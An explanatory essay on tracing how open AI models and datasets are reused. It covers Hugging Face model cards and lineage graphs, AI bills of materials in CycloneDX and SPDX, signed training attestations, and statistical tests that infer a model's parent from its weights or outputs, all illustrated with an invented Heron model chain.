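# Tracing how open AI models and datasets are reused

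## What is reused, and what records exist

Tracing the reuse of open AI models and datasets means finding out who has adapted them, which products contain them, and what people do with those products. Software engineers already do part of this for ordinary code. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that package managers such as Maven and npm tie each component to a source, a version and a licence through a file that lists what a program needs. Model sharing developed without such a system. It has a handful of records that different people write for different reasons, and how much those records can show is disputed, especially when someone uses a model to cause harm.

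### Models, datasets and the hub

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model does its task well. A dataset is a collection of texts, images or other examples that developers use to train or test models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few well-known releases provide both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders therefore usually lack a full account of what went into a popular model.

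Developers share models and datasets on model hubs, sites that host them for download. Hugging Face, run by the company of the same name, has been the main hub since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of download histories. Each model there has its own repository, a folder with a version history. The repository holds the model's weights, some technical files and a page of documentation.

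The hub is large and growing fast. It has more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (small applications that run on the hub), according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report of 1 December on Hugging Face's autumn survey. In late October, the live counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found about 100,000 models created in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025.

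Most of these models are rarely downloaded. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports figures from an earlier survey by the company: in the first seven months of 2026, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That concentration helps anyone who wants to follow the popular models, but does little to help someone looking for one dangerous model that forty people have downloaded.

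### How one model becomes another

When a developer makes a new model directly from an existing one, the existing model is the parent and the new one is a derivative. The first model in a chain is the base model. Developers can make derivatives in several ways, which leave different traces.

In fine-tuning, a developer starts from the parent model's weights and continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as medical questions or legal contracts. This produces a complete new set of weights, normally in the same arrangement as the parent's.

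An adapter leaves the parent model's weights unchanged and adds a small trainable part. In LoRA, a common method, a grid of weights *W* stays fixed and the adapted model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin grids learned in training. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The developer can publish *B* and *A* alone, but they are useless without the parent.

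Quantization rounds off a model's weights. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and roughly 14 at 4 bits, which is small enough for a good home computer. Quantization adds nothing new to the model, but the quantized copy may be the version most people run. On the hub's listing in late October 2026, DeepSeek's own upload of its V4.1 Flash model showed 117,000 downloads and a quantized copy from the research group ISTA-DASLab showed 1.38 million, so tracking only the original would have missed most of the downloads.

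Merging combines two or more models without any training, in the simplest case by averaging their corresponding weights. Because a merged model has several parents, the ancestry of models on a hub forms a network rather than a family tree.

Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a larger one. No weights pass from parent to derivative, and the two may have quite different designs, so distillation is the hardest of these methods to see from the outside. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page lists fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized as the relations between models. An uploader who wants to disclose distillation has no label that fits and must explain it in free text.

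### Who writes the records

The most familiar record is the model card, the document that accompanies a published model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short, structured account of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed a similar document for data, the datasheet, in which a dataset's makers explain why and how they collected the data and what uses suit it. Both documents were meant to help readers decide whether to use a model or dataset. Tracing reuse became a purpose only later, and the format is not designed for it.

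On Hugging Face the card is a text file with a block of metadata at the top, which software can read. The fields that matter most for tracing name the parent model, the training datasets and the licence. The card of a fine-tuned model might begin like this:

```
license: apache-2.0
base_model: heron-labs/Heron-8B
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
- northfield-uni/PlainLetters
```

Despite its name, the `base_model` field usually holds the immediate parent, which may itself be a derivative. A merged model lists two or more.

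The uploader writes all this, by hand or in a web form that suggests entries, and some software libraries fill in part of it automatically. Increasingly, the uploader is a program. According to 凤凰网, about one in seven new repositories in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says cards are recommended but not required, and many fields stay empty.

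The hub's web form checks that the task label is valid, and if the uploader does not state how the model relates to its parent, the hub's software infers a likely answer. But the company's instructions describe no step for confirming that the named parent is correct or that the list of datasets is complete, and a false entry looks the same as a true one.

The configuration file, usually `config.json`, records the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Software generally writes it when a developer saves the model. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, reads this file before it loads any weights. Loading often fails if the dimensions are wrong, which makes the file a more dependable record in that respect.

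The test covers only the model's shape, though. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file for rockchatbot, a small chatbot. It lists 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, the same figures as many other relatives of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The first line also contains the name `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`, a useful clue to the parent model, but rockchatbot would load just as well if someone deleted it.

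An application's developers list the software components it needs in a dependency manifest, such as `package.json` in JavaScript or `pom.xml` in Java. The package manager checks this list during installation, which fails if a listed component does not exist. Manifests would be excellent records for tracing models if they listed them, but they typically list only code packages. The application instead loads a model through a line of code that names a repository on the hub, or from a file that someone has copied into a folder. A manifest can therefore show that an application uses the Transformers library, but not which of the vast number of models supported by the library it loads. Bills of materials, which are inventories that can list models and datasets alongside code, are an attempt to fix this.

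The hub's software assembles the last of these records, the lineage graph, from the parent fields on millions of cards. It shows the result on each model's page as a "model tree", with parents above and derivatives below. Users can also search for everything that names a given parent. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, an application that runs on the hub as a Space can also appear on a model's page if its developer links the two.

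The graph therefore shows parentage as uploaders have stated it. If a fine-tuned model does not name its parent, every quantized copy and merge that descends from it also loses its connection to the base model. Counts of derivatives are uncertain for the same reason. In a spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. By the end of November, the narrower count had passed 170,000. Both ways of counting are valid, but they depend on different information that uploaders chose to enter.

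### One chain from dataset to user

An invented example shows how the records fit together and where they stop. A university team publishes PlainLetters, a dataset of business correspondence. A company, Heron Labs, trains a base model called Heron-8B on a large body of text that includes PlainLetters, and releases the weights without disclosing the training text. A freelance developer fine-tunes Heron-8B on letters from her own clients and uploads the result as Heron-Letters, with a careful model card. A hobbyist then makes a 4-bit copy of Heron-Letters. On the upload form, he names Heron-8B as the parent instead of Heron-Letters, because Heron-8B is better known. A small software firm downloads his file and builds it into Quill, a desktop program that drafts letters. A customer buys Quill and installs it on a laptop.

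| Step | Record that exists | Record that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| PlainLetters (dataset) | Its documentation page on the hub | Any link to Heron-8B |
| Heron-8B (base model) | Model card with licence; configuration file | The list of training datasets |
| Heron-Letters (fine-tune) | Model card that names the right parent; configuration file | The clients' letters, which are private |
| The 4-bit copy | Model card that names Heron-8B | The link to Heron-Letters, its true parent |
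| Quill (application) | Dependency manifest with the library that runs the model | The name of the model |
| The user | Perhaps a few files on the laptop | Any record that an outsider can see |

Suppose the freelancer discovers that Heron-Letters sometimes repeats her clients' bank details, and takes it down. She finds no copies in the lineage graph, because the hobbyist's upload is listed under Heron-8B, among perhaps thousands of others. Even if she finds the upload, nothing on the hub links it to Quill. The hub counted the firm's download once but was not involved after that, because Quill's customers received the model from the firm.

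The freelancer is asking two questions. The first, *What was this made from?*, is about ancestry. The hub's records contain information on this, whether good or bad. A complete answer would list every derivative's true parents and every model's datasets. The second, *What contains it?*, is about applications. Most of the answer is outside the hub, in program code and manifests that the public can read for open-source software but generally cannot for a commercial product like Quill.

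Records of a model's ancestry or contents, however complete, cannot answer the question *What is it used for?* One of Quill's customers writes to her landlord about a broken boiler, and another writes four hundred letters in the name of a bank. The dataset, model, 4-bit file and application are the same in both cases, so those records are the same too. Telling the two apart requires evidence of the use itself, such as a log on the machine that runs the model, a complaint from a victim or a police file. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep such logs. When the model runs on a laptop, usually nobody but the user has them.

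People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another, and real listings encourage this. One of the trending models on Hugging Face in late October 2026 was a quantized version of the image generator Qwen-Image-2.1. It had "Uncensored" in its name and 2.18 million downloads. The listing is good evidence that this derivative exists and is popular, but it does not show how many applications contain the model or what pictures anyone has made with it.

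## The case for complete machine-readable records

Most of the gaps in the Heron chain come from missing or incorrect records. Some people argue that this could be fixed if every model, dataset and application came with an inventory in a standard format, which software would produce automatically. Anyone could then follow a component along the chain. The idea comes from software security, where similar inventories already work for ordinary code.

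### From software parts lists to AI parts lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a piece of software's components. According to *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalised it in 2018, modelling it on manufacturers' parts lists. An SBOM gives each component's name, version and origin, which can be checked against public catalogues of known flaws.

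An inventory of a program's components helps when someone finds a new flaw in one of them. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in many Java programs, often several layers deep in their dependencies. A company with a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each product could search those records for the library's name and the affected versions, instead of having to examine its products one by one.

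Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, tested such a search on the software around AI systems. They recorded 6,520 software components in 17 data-science workflows, checked them against two public vulnerability databases and found 181 distinct vulnerabilities. In a benchmark against established scanners, 96.2% of the matches were correct, but the search missed about one vulnerability in twelve, mostly because of undeclared components and ambiguous version numbers. Analysts' time per validation cycle fell from 110 minutes to 41. They describe the evaluation as controlled and replay-based, so organisations may see smaller gains in daily operation.

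An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, adds models, datasets and training details to the inventory of software components. These are needed because a model can be faulty even when all its code is sound. If a training dataset turns out to contain private medical letters, a list of code packages will not help the owner find the affected models. An AIBOM can also extend the usual search for software flaws to models. In the design by Safronov and colleagues, records connect the training code to the weights it produced and to the system that runs them, so the owner can start from a flaw in a data-processing library and find every model trained with it.

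The strongest argument for complete records is that they would let people act on a warning about a component they did not know they had. In the Heron example, Quill's record would list the 4-bit copy, and the copy's record would list Heron-Letters. When the freelancer announced that her model repeats bank details, the software firm could search its records for Heron-Letters and find Quill, even if nobody there had heard of her model.

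Interest in AIBOMs is growing. *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends them for safety evaluations, supplier checks and investigations after an incident. *AIBOM Fields Explained*, from the software company Redwerk, reports that the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published guidance in May 2026 listing 50 minimum elements for such a record, and that corporate buyers now use the list.

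### Two standard formats

CycloneDX began as an OWASP project and has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5. Ecma International published version 1.7 as an international standard, *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). A model in CycloneDX is a component of type `machine-learning-model`, identified by a package URL that combines the hub, owner, repository and commit hash (a code for one exact version of the repository). Uploaders often put several quantized versions of a model in one repository, and each file can have its own package URL. A firm such as Quill's maker could therefore record exactly which file it shipped.

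The record lists parents under `pedigree`, in `ancestors`. It can list datasets as separate components with their own identifiers or describe them in place. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends describing private data in place, so readers can learn that the data exists without getting access to it.

The format allows more precision than it requires. The guide's own example of a fine-tuned model names a Llama 3.2 repository from Meta as the parent but omits the commit hash, so a reader would know where the parent came from but not which version was used.

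The other main format is SPDX, the System Package Data Exchange. Version 3.0.1 covers AI models and datasets as well as software (SPDX, 2024). It has an AI profile for matters such as a model's architecture, training and performance, and a Dataset profile for the sources, collection and quality of data. Many of the fields are optional. According to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a list of the AI fields, a record can omit a model's type, limitations and energy consumption.

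SPDX's AI profile requires each AI package to have exactly one declared licence, which is the one the maker states, and exactly one concluded licence, which is the one the record's author believes applies. The two can differ, for example when someone publishes a derivative under a licence that the parent's terms do not allow. It would help to record parentage the same way, because uploaders get that wrong too, but the profile's conformance rules cover only licences, so a record can conform without naming a parent or a training dataset.

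### A record for Heron-Letters

In CycloneDX, a short record for the freelancer's model could look like this, with the long codes cut short:

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": { "component": {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "Heron-Letters",
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/freelancer/Heron-Letters@7d1f...",
    "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
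    "pedigree": { "ancestors": [ {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Heron-8B",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/heron-labs/Heron-8B@c41e..."
    } ] },
    "modelCard": { "modelParameters": { "datasets": [ {
      "type": "dataset",
      "name": "Business letters from private clients",
      "classification": "confidential"
    } ] } },
    "components": [ {
      "type": "file",
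      "name": "model.safetensors",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5b0e..." } ]
    } ]
  } }
}
```

Much of this is already on her model card. The commit hash after "Heron-8B@" is new and identifies the version of the parent she used. The file hash in the last entry is also new and identifies the weights wherever they end up. If the software firm had a file of unknown origin, it could compute the file's hash and look for a record containing that hash.

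The freelancer does not have to write the record by hand. OWASP runs a free generator that produces a CycloneDX file from the name of a model on Hugging Face. The program fills in the fields from the repository's metadata, card, licence, configuration and external links, then gives the record a completeness score out of 100. Erfan and colleagues explain that the score has five parts: 20 points each for required fields, general metadata and basic facts about the component, 30 for model-card content and 10 for external links. A model with half of the model-card fields filled in would get 15 points for that part. The program then deducts between 5% and 25% if too many important or critical fields are empty. The average score for nearly 98,000 models was 54.

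The score has a serious flaw for tracing ancestry, because none of the fields that Erfan and colleagues tabulate is for the parent model. A record can gain points for giving the class of the model's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, but not for naming the parent. The generator also works after the fact, from whatever the uploader wrote. For the 4-bit copy, it would find Heron-8B on the hobbyist's page, and anyone who relied on its output would repeat his mistake.

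SPDX has fewer such tools. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents a generator for SPDX's AI profile that users can extend with plug-ins, and says that practical tools for producing standard-compliant records are scarce.

### From a statement to signed evidence

Several research groups have proposed records that do not depend on trusting the uploader. Their designs combine a few techniques, most of them from software security.

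Hashing alone could have prevented the hobbyist's mistake. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash, which is 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. If someone changes a single weight in Heron-Letters, its hash changes completely, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If the hobbyist's quantization program had computed the hash of the file it was given and written it into the record, that hash would have matched the one for Heron-Letters, whatever he typed on the form.

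The next technique is the digital signature. The freelancer signs her record with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key's holder signed exactly this text. Signing the model's file hash protects the model in the same way. The Open Source Security Foundation has a project for signing models. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes the project as a crucial building block, though it does not track lineage by itself.

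An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a component. The obvious time to make one is during training, and the obvious witness is the platform that does the training. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform of this kind:

1. An engineer submits a dataset, a model and the training settings through a restricted interface.
2. A worker program trains the model inside an isolated container and records the settings and the software environment.
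3. The worker hashes every input and output, and lists the hashes in a signed attestation that follows in-toto, an existing framework for recording the steps of software production.
4. The worker writes a CycloneDX record that refers to the attestation, and signs that too.
5. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash.

The engineer cannot edit the record, but she also cannot run her own code, because a user who could run any program on the worker could falsify the attestation.

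*Atlas* goes further by linking the steps. Each attestation contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a checker can trace a finished model back through fine-tuning to the original data. The attestations go into a transparency log, a public list that its operator can only add to. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Altering an old entry would change that final hash, and anyone who had kept an earlier copy would notice, so an uploader in a licence dispute could not quietly replace the parent in last year's record.

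*Atlas* also reduces the need to trust whoever owns the computers. It runs training inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware measures the software that loads there and backs the attestation with a key generated inside. If a cloud company swapped the training program, the measurement would change. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to rely on such hardware because of its cost, its dependence on particular suppliers and its history of leaks through side channels, such as timing. *Atlas* treats side-channel attacks as out of scope.

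*TAIBOM* covers the longest part of the chain, with signed, versioned records for datasets, training code, weights and settings, and for the finished system that people use. A firm could use these records to check that the weights in its product have not changed since training. *TAIBOM* criticises CycloneDX and SPDX for lacking signed links of this kind. Neither format requires them, but the criticism understates what the formats allow, since *AIBoMGen* puts its signatures inside ordinary CycloneDX records.

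The groups tested their designs to very different degrees.

| Design | What the authors tested | Cost they measured |
|---|---|---|
| *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche and colleagues) | TensorFlow training jobs on one machine with a laptop processor | About 0.4 seconds per record, for jobs that took 13 to 231 seconds |
| *Atlas* (Spoczynski and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of the language model BERT and of a BGE reranker, which sorts search results | Less than 8% extra training time, in preliminary tests |
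| *TAIBOM* (Safronov and colleagues) | A comparison with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four use cases, without measurements | None reported |
| AIBOMs for secure research environments (Radanliev and colleagues) | 17 workflows, and a load test at 1,000 records an hour | 2.3 seconds per record to look up vulnerabilities |

Keeping these records seems to require little computing. Hashing takes longer for larger files, and the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill about 16 gigabytes, but hashing them would still take a small fraction of the computing needed to train the model.

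The restrictions are the bigger obstacle. *AIBoMGen* accepts only approved TensorFlow jobs that classify or predict from tables and images, so the freelancer could not have fine-tuned Heron-8B on it. *Atlas* handles language models but reports that support for attesting graphics processors, which perform most of the computation in training large models, is still incomplete. The reranker tests used base models of around two billion parameters. None of these experiments shows what would happen on a public hub, where thousands of strangers choose their own tools.

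Standard formats also help only if people follow them. The sample record that Radanliev and colleagues publish gives the model's type as `ai-model`, but CycloneDX uses `machine-learning-model`. Their checking script accepts the record because the script allows any text in that field, but a program that searched for the CycloneDX name would miss it.

### What a signature does not prove

A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the statement is true. If the hobbyist had signed his record, the signature would confirm that he wrote it, but the record would still name the wrong parent.

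Attestation during training addresses this well when the inputs are already known. Someone who fine-tunes Heron-Letters on a platform like *AIBoMGen* cannot pass the result off as a fine-tune of Heron-8B, because the platform hashes the file it receives. But a user could download Heron-Letters, change one weight slightly outside the platform and submit the file as his own model. The hash would match nothing on record. The platform would correctly attest that he had trained from this unknown model, but the record would not link it to the freelancer.

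Datasets have the same weakness. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data, which someone has altered to make the model misbehave, passes their checks as long as the format is valid. Safronov and colleagues warn more generally that "trusted" does not mean secure, because their scheme assumes honest data providers and signing authorities. They have not settled how to withdraw trust once it has been granted. If a signed dataset turns out to be poisoned, every signature further down the chain remains valid until someone revokes it.

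Signed chains are therefore most useful to buyers who can reject anything that lacks one. A hospital could require an attested history for every model it installs, back to a base model from a company it knows. A supplier with an unexplained file in the chain would lose the contract. On an open hub, the uploader faces no penalty for an unexplained file, and people can still download the model.

### Backward and forward tracing

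Even a complete and truthful record helps with only half of tracing reuse. Backward tracing finds what went into a component, while forward tracing finds what other people made from it. A bill of materials is a tool for backward tracing, since its author knows the ingredients but cannot know who will use the result. CycloneDX has a field for descendants, but it is meant for variants that are already known when someone creates the record. Heron Labs could not have listed Heron-Letters there when it released Heron-8B, because Heron-Letters did not exist yet.

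The Log4j search can go from a component to a list of products that contain it because the company has the SBOMs for all its own products. The volunteers who maintain Log4j could not run the same search across the world's software, because other people hold those SBOMs, and the freelancer has the same problem.

Forward tracing needs a registry, a shared collection of records, and a reverse index built from it. A program would read each record and file the component it describes under each of its ingredients. With correct records for the Heron chain, the index would contain these entries:

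```
Heron-8B       ->  Heron-Letters
Heron-Letters  ->  4-bit copy
4-bit copy     ->  Quill
```

The freelancer could look up her own model, find the 4-bit copy, look that up and arrive at Quill.

The program is simple, and Hugging Face's lineage graph is already an index of this kind for models whose uploaders named a parent. Filling the registry is much harder. Quill's maker would have to submit a record, although it may not want competitors to know which model Quill uses. The records would have to include file hashes as well as addresses, because a model copied to another hub gets a new address. The registry would also have to keep a model's entry after the model disappears from the hub, since that is often when people most need it.

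Existing designs supply some of the parts. The transparency log in *Atlas* contains the links a reverse index would need, but the checks that Spoczynski and colleagues describe trace a model back to its sources. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave it to future work to link separate AIBOMs automatically into a full lineage chain.

Recalls may not require a full public registry. The freelancer could publish a warning with the hash of Heron-Letters, and every firm with complete records could check its own products, as firms did for Log4j. Alternatively, a registry could keep firms' records private and forward warnings to those affected, so that the freelancer's message would reach Quill's maker without revealing the maker's name to her. Either arrangement would protect Quill's customers, provided that the hobbyist recorded the right parent.

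Neither would help much with someone who does not want to be found. A person who removes a model's refusals to run a fraud has no reason to register the result, and no warning will persuade him to delete it. To connect the modified model with its parent, an investigator would need evidence that does not depend on the fraudster's cooperation, and the most obvious place to look is the model itself.

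## The case for inferring lineage from the models themselves

Supporters of inferred lineage, which means working out a model's parent from its files, weights or outputs, argue that inherited weights are better evidence of parentage than anything an uploader declares. For example, someone who modifies a model to stop it refusing requests and uploads the result can leave the parent field blank, but has to publish the weights for others to download, and those weights began as a copy of the parent's.

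There are good reasons to distrust the documentation of a model's lineage. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage. Where documentation exists, it can contain mistakes that no reader would notice. For example, the documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model from the research group EleutherAI that researchers often use to study training, lists its training data as a text collection without duplicates. Tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found overwhelming evidence that the model was trained on the version with duplicates.

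Other uploaders have a motive to lie. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own from scratch, which lets it ignore the licence. Testing the model doesn't require the startup's cooperation. It also works on the millions of models already online, whose makers are unlikely to write bills of materials for them now.

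The available tests depend on what the tester can see. For an open-weight model, that includes the weights. If a company has built a derivative into an online service, the tester can usually only send it text and read the answers.

### Tests that read the weights

The raw distance between two models' weights is hard to interpret, because long fine-tuning can move a model further from its parent than some unrelated models are from each other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) solves this by working out how similar two unrelated models would be by chance.

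Their method relies on a symmetry in neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small computing elements whose results the layer combines. Shuffling the units within a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. Training begins with random weights and normally applies the same rule to every unit, whatever its position, so it was just as likely to produce a shuffled copy of a model as the original.

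Fine-tuning, however, leaves the units in place. Unit 5 of Heron-Letters still resembles unit 5 of Heron-8B, and an unrelated model has no reason to share that order. To compare model A with model B, the tester measures their similarity, shuffles A's hidden units at random *T* times, and measures the similarity to B after each shuffle. Ignoring ties, which Zhu and colleagues break at random, the result is:

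*p* = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar to B as the original A) / (*T* + 1)

If A and B began from independent random weights, the original order of A's units has no special relation to B. The original is then equally likely to take any rank among the *T* + 1 versions, so its chance of coming first is exactly 1/(*T* + 1). The test is therefore exact without an estimate of how similar unrelated models usually are. It is valid whatever data either model was trained on, and the tester does not have to trust B's maker.

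With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which is too weak as evidence for a serious accusation. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster method, which matches each hidden unit in A one-to-one with a similar unit in B and checks whether the matched units have the same positions. For independent models, the matching is a random shuffle with known statistics, so the tester can calculate the p-value directly, even when it is very small, and combine evidence from all layers.

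They tried this on 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter design, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs received extremely small p-values. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model that was trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text) after Llama 2, more than a third of Llama 2's own training. Its p-value was still below 10⁻³⁰⁰. To check for false alarms, they trained two models with the same design and text but different random starting weights. The p-values for that pair ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, as expected for unrelated models.

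The exact test requires two models of the same design and assumes nobody has altered either one to hide its origin. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues offer a second test that pairs the two models' hidden units twice, using a different internal signal each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but it behaved like an exact test in their experiments. It can also find a shared part inside two otherwise different models. They used it to identify which layers Meta had cut down in Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

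Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model that an anonymous user uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2024 without naming a parent. Other users argued over whether it was a leaked model from the French company Mistral or a derivative of Llama 2. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, publicly confirmed that it was both, writing that a customer's employee had leaked an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2.

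Mensch's admission established where Miqu came from, and a year later the test confirmed its link to Llama 2. The test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for Miqu and Llama 2 70B, while two unrelated models of the same size had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2. The test alone would have established this link, but not that Mistral had made Miqu or how it reached the hub.

### From pairs to family trees

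Earlier weight-based tools such as HuRef test one suspect model against one designated source, according to the overview in *Who Built This Model?* (2026). *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) describes a method that aims to recover a whole family of models at once. It measures the distance between the weights of each pair of models, then uses a standard algorithm to find the tree that connects all the models with the smallest total distance.

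In the Heron example, suppose the distance from Heron-8B to Heron-Letters is 10, from Heron-Letters to the 4-bit copy is 2, and from Heron-8B to the 4-bit copy is 11. The hobbyist's version puts both models directly under Heron-8B, for a total distance of 21. Putting the copy under Heron-Letters reduces the total to 12, so the algorithm would correct his mistake without using his model card.

A third arrangement, in which Heron-Letters descends from the 4-bit copy, has a total of 13. Distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot reliably rule out this arrangement. To decide which of two linked models is the parent, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. They assume that further training changes kurtosis in a consistent direction.

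Weight distance seems to find the links well. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built 25 small families of seven or nine models and used weight distance as a reference method. It recovered every link, but not its direction. The conditions were clean, since every member of each family was present and none was a merge. On a hub, the true parent may be private or deleted, and the algorithm would then attach its child to the nearest remaining model.

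### Tests that read only the answers

When the weights are unavailable, a tester can check whether two models give the same answers. But it is hard to know how much agreement to expect from unrelated models, since any two competent models will continue "the capital of France is" in the same way.

Nikolić and colleagues address this by adding control models, which are similar in purpose to the suspected parent but known not to be ancestors of the suspect. The test has three steps:

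1. The tester gives all the models the same *T* short random prompts, chosen to avoid obvious continuations, and records the next token from each.
2. For each model, she calculates the share of prompts on which it agrees with the suspect. For the suspected parent *f* and the suspect *g*, this is *μ* = (number of prompts where *f* and *g* give the same token) / *T*.
3. She checks whether *μ* is significantly higher than the suspect's agreement with every control, using a correction that keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

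Suppose the suspected parent agrees with the suspect model on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest control agrees with it on 480. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a billion tests, so the test reports a link.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the links that existed. With more prompts, it found more true links but also reported more false ones. The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. If two unrelated models really are alike, perhaps because both learned from the same medical texts, more prompts will lower the p-value for a false link.

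The choice of controls matters just as much. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of reported links were correct in a benchmark of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% were correct in a more varied benchmark. A tester who suspects that one coding model was derived from another needs other coding models as controls, or ordinary programming patterns will look like inheritance.

The test's accuracy also depends on the format of the prompts. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) ran the test on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. It did little better than guessing when many of the source models received plain text and the suspects received the same text in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the test separated related from unrelated pairs almost perfectly. Commercial services often add hidden instructions to a user's text, so an investigator testing one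 may get something closer to the weaker result.

Stemma reduces this problem by asking multiple-choice questions. It selects 40 to which the source model consistently gives unusual wrong answers, then checks whether the suspect model chooses the same ones. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out which text was copied from which. When set to falsely link 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs, compared with 19.4% for the test by Nikolić and colleagues under the same conditions. It also remained effective when Zhang and colleagues added role-play instructions, retrieved documents or different sampling settings.

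### A test based on the order of training

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid control models by using the order of a model's training data. Developers usually shuffle this data, which makes the order unique to one training run. Models tend to retain recent examples better than early ones, so a finished model assigns slightly higher probabilities to text from late in training. A derivative inherits this pattern, while an independent model's probabilities should be unrelated to the order of another developer's data.

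For each training example *x* at position *t*, the tester asks the suspect model how probable it considers the text. She then computes the rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far two orderings agree:

*φ* = rank correlation between log-probability of *x* and position *t*

Because the order was random, the statistics of *φ* for an independent model are known and the p-value is exact, however similar the two models' data are. The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but it becomes clear over many examples. The tester can make it easier to detect by subtracting an unrelated model's score, which helps correct for some texts being easier to predict than others.

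The researchers tested 41 derivatives of the Pythia and OLMo families, whose training data is public. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of them. The finding about pythia-2.8b-deduped came from the same method, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

The main obstacle is that the test needs the ordered training data, which few developers publish. A company can run the test privately on its own models, but outsiders must then take its word for the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of one harmless portion, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can verify a claim without seeing the rest.

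Researchers have also tried to identify a model from text alone, such as the posts of a suspected social media bot. This comes closer to evidence of use than any other lineage test because it starts from text that someone has published with the model. One version needs at least several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most accounts write. Another retrains copies of the original model on the last part of its training data in a new order, then checks whether the original assigns the text a higher probability than the copies do. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, but a quarter of the p-values were above 0.06. In small-scale tests, the signal disappeared after fine-tuning on data equal to about 1% of the original training set.

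### Telling a parent from a sibling

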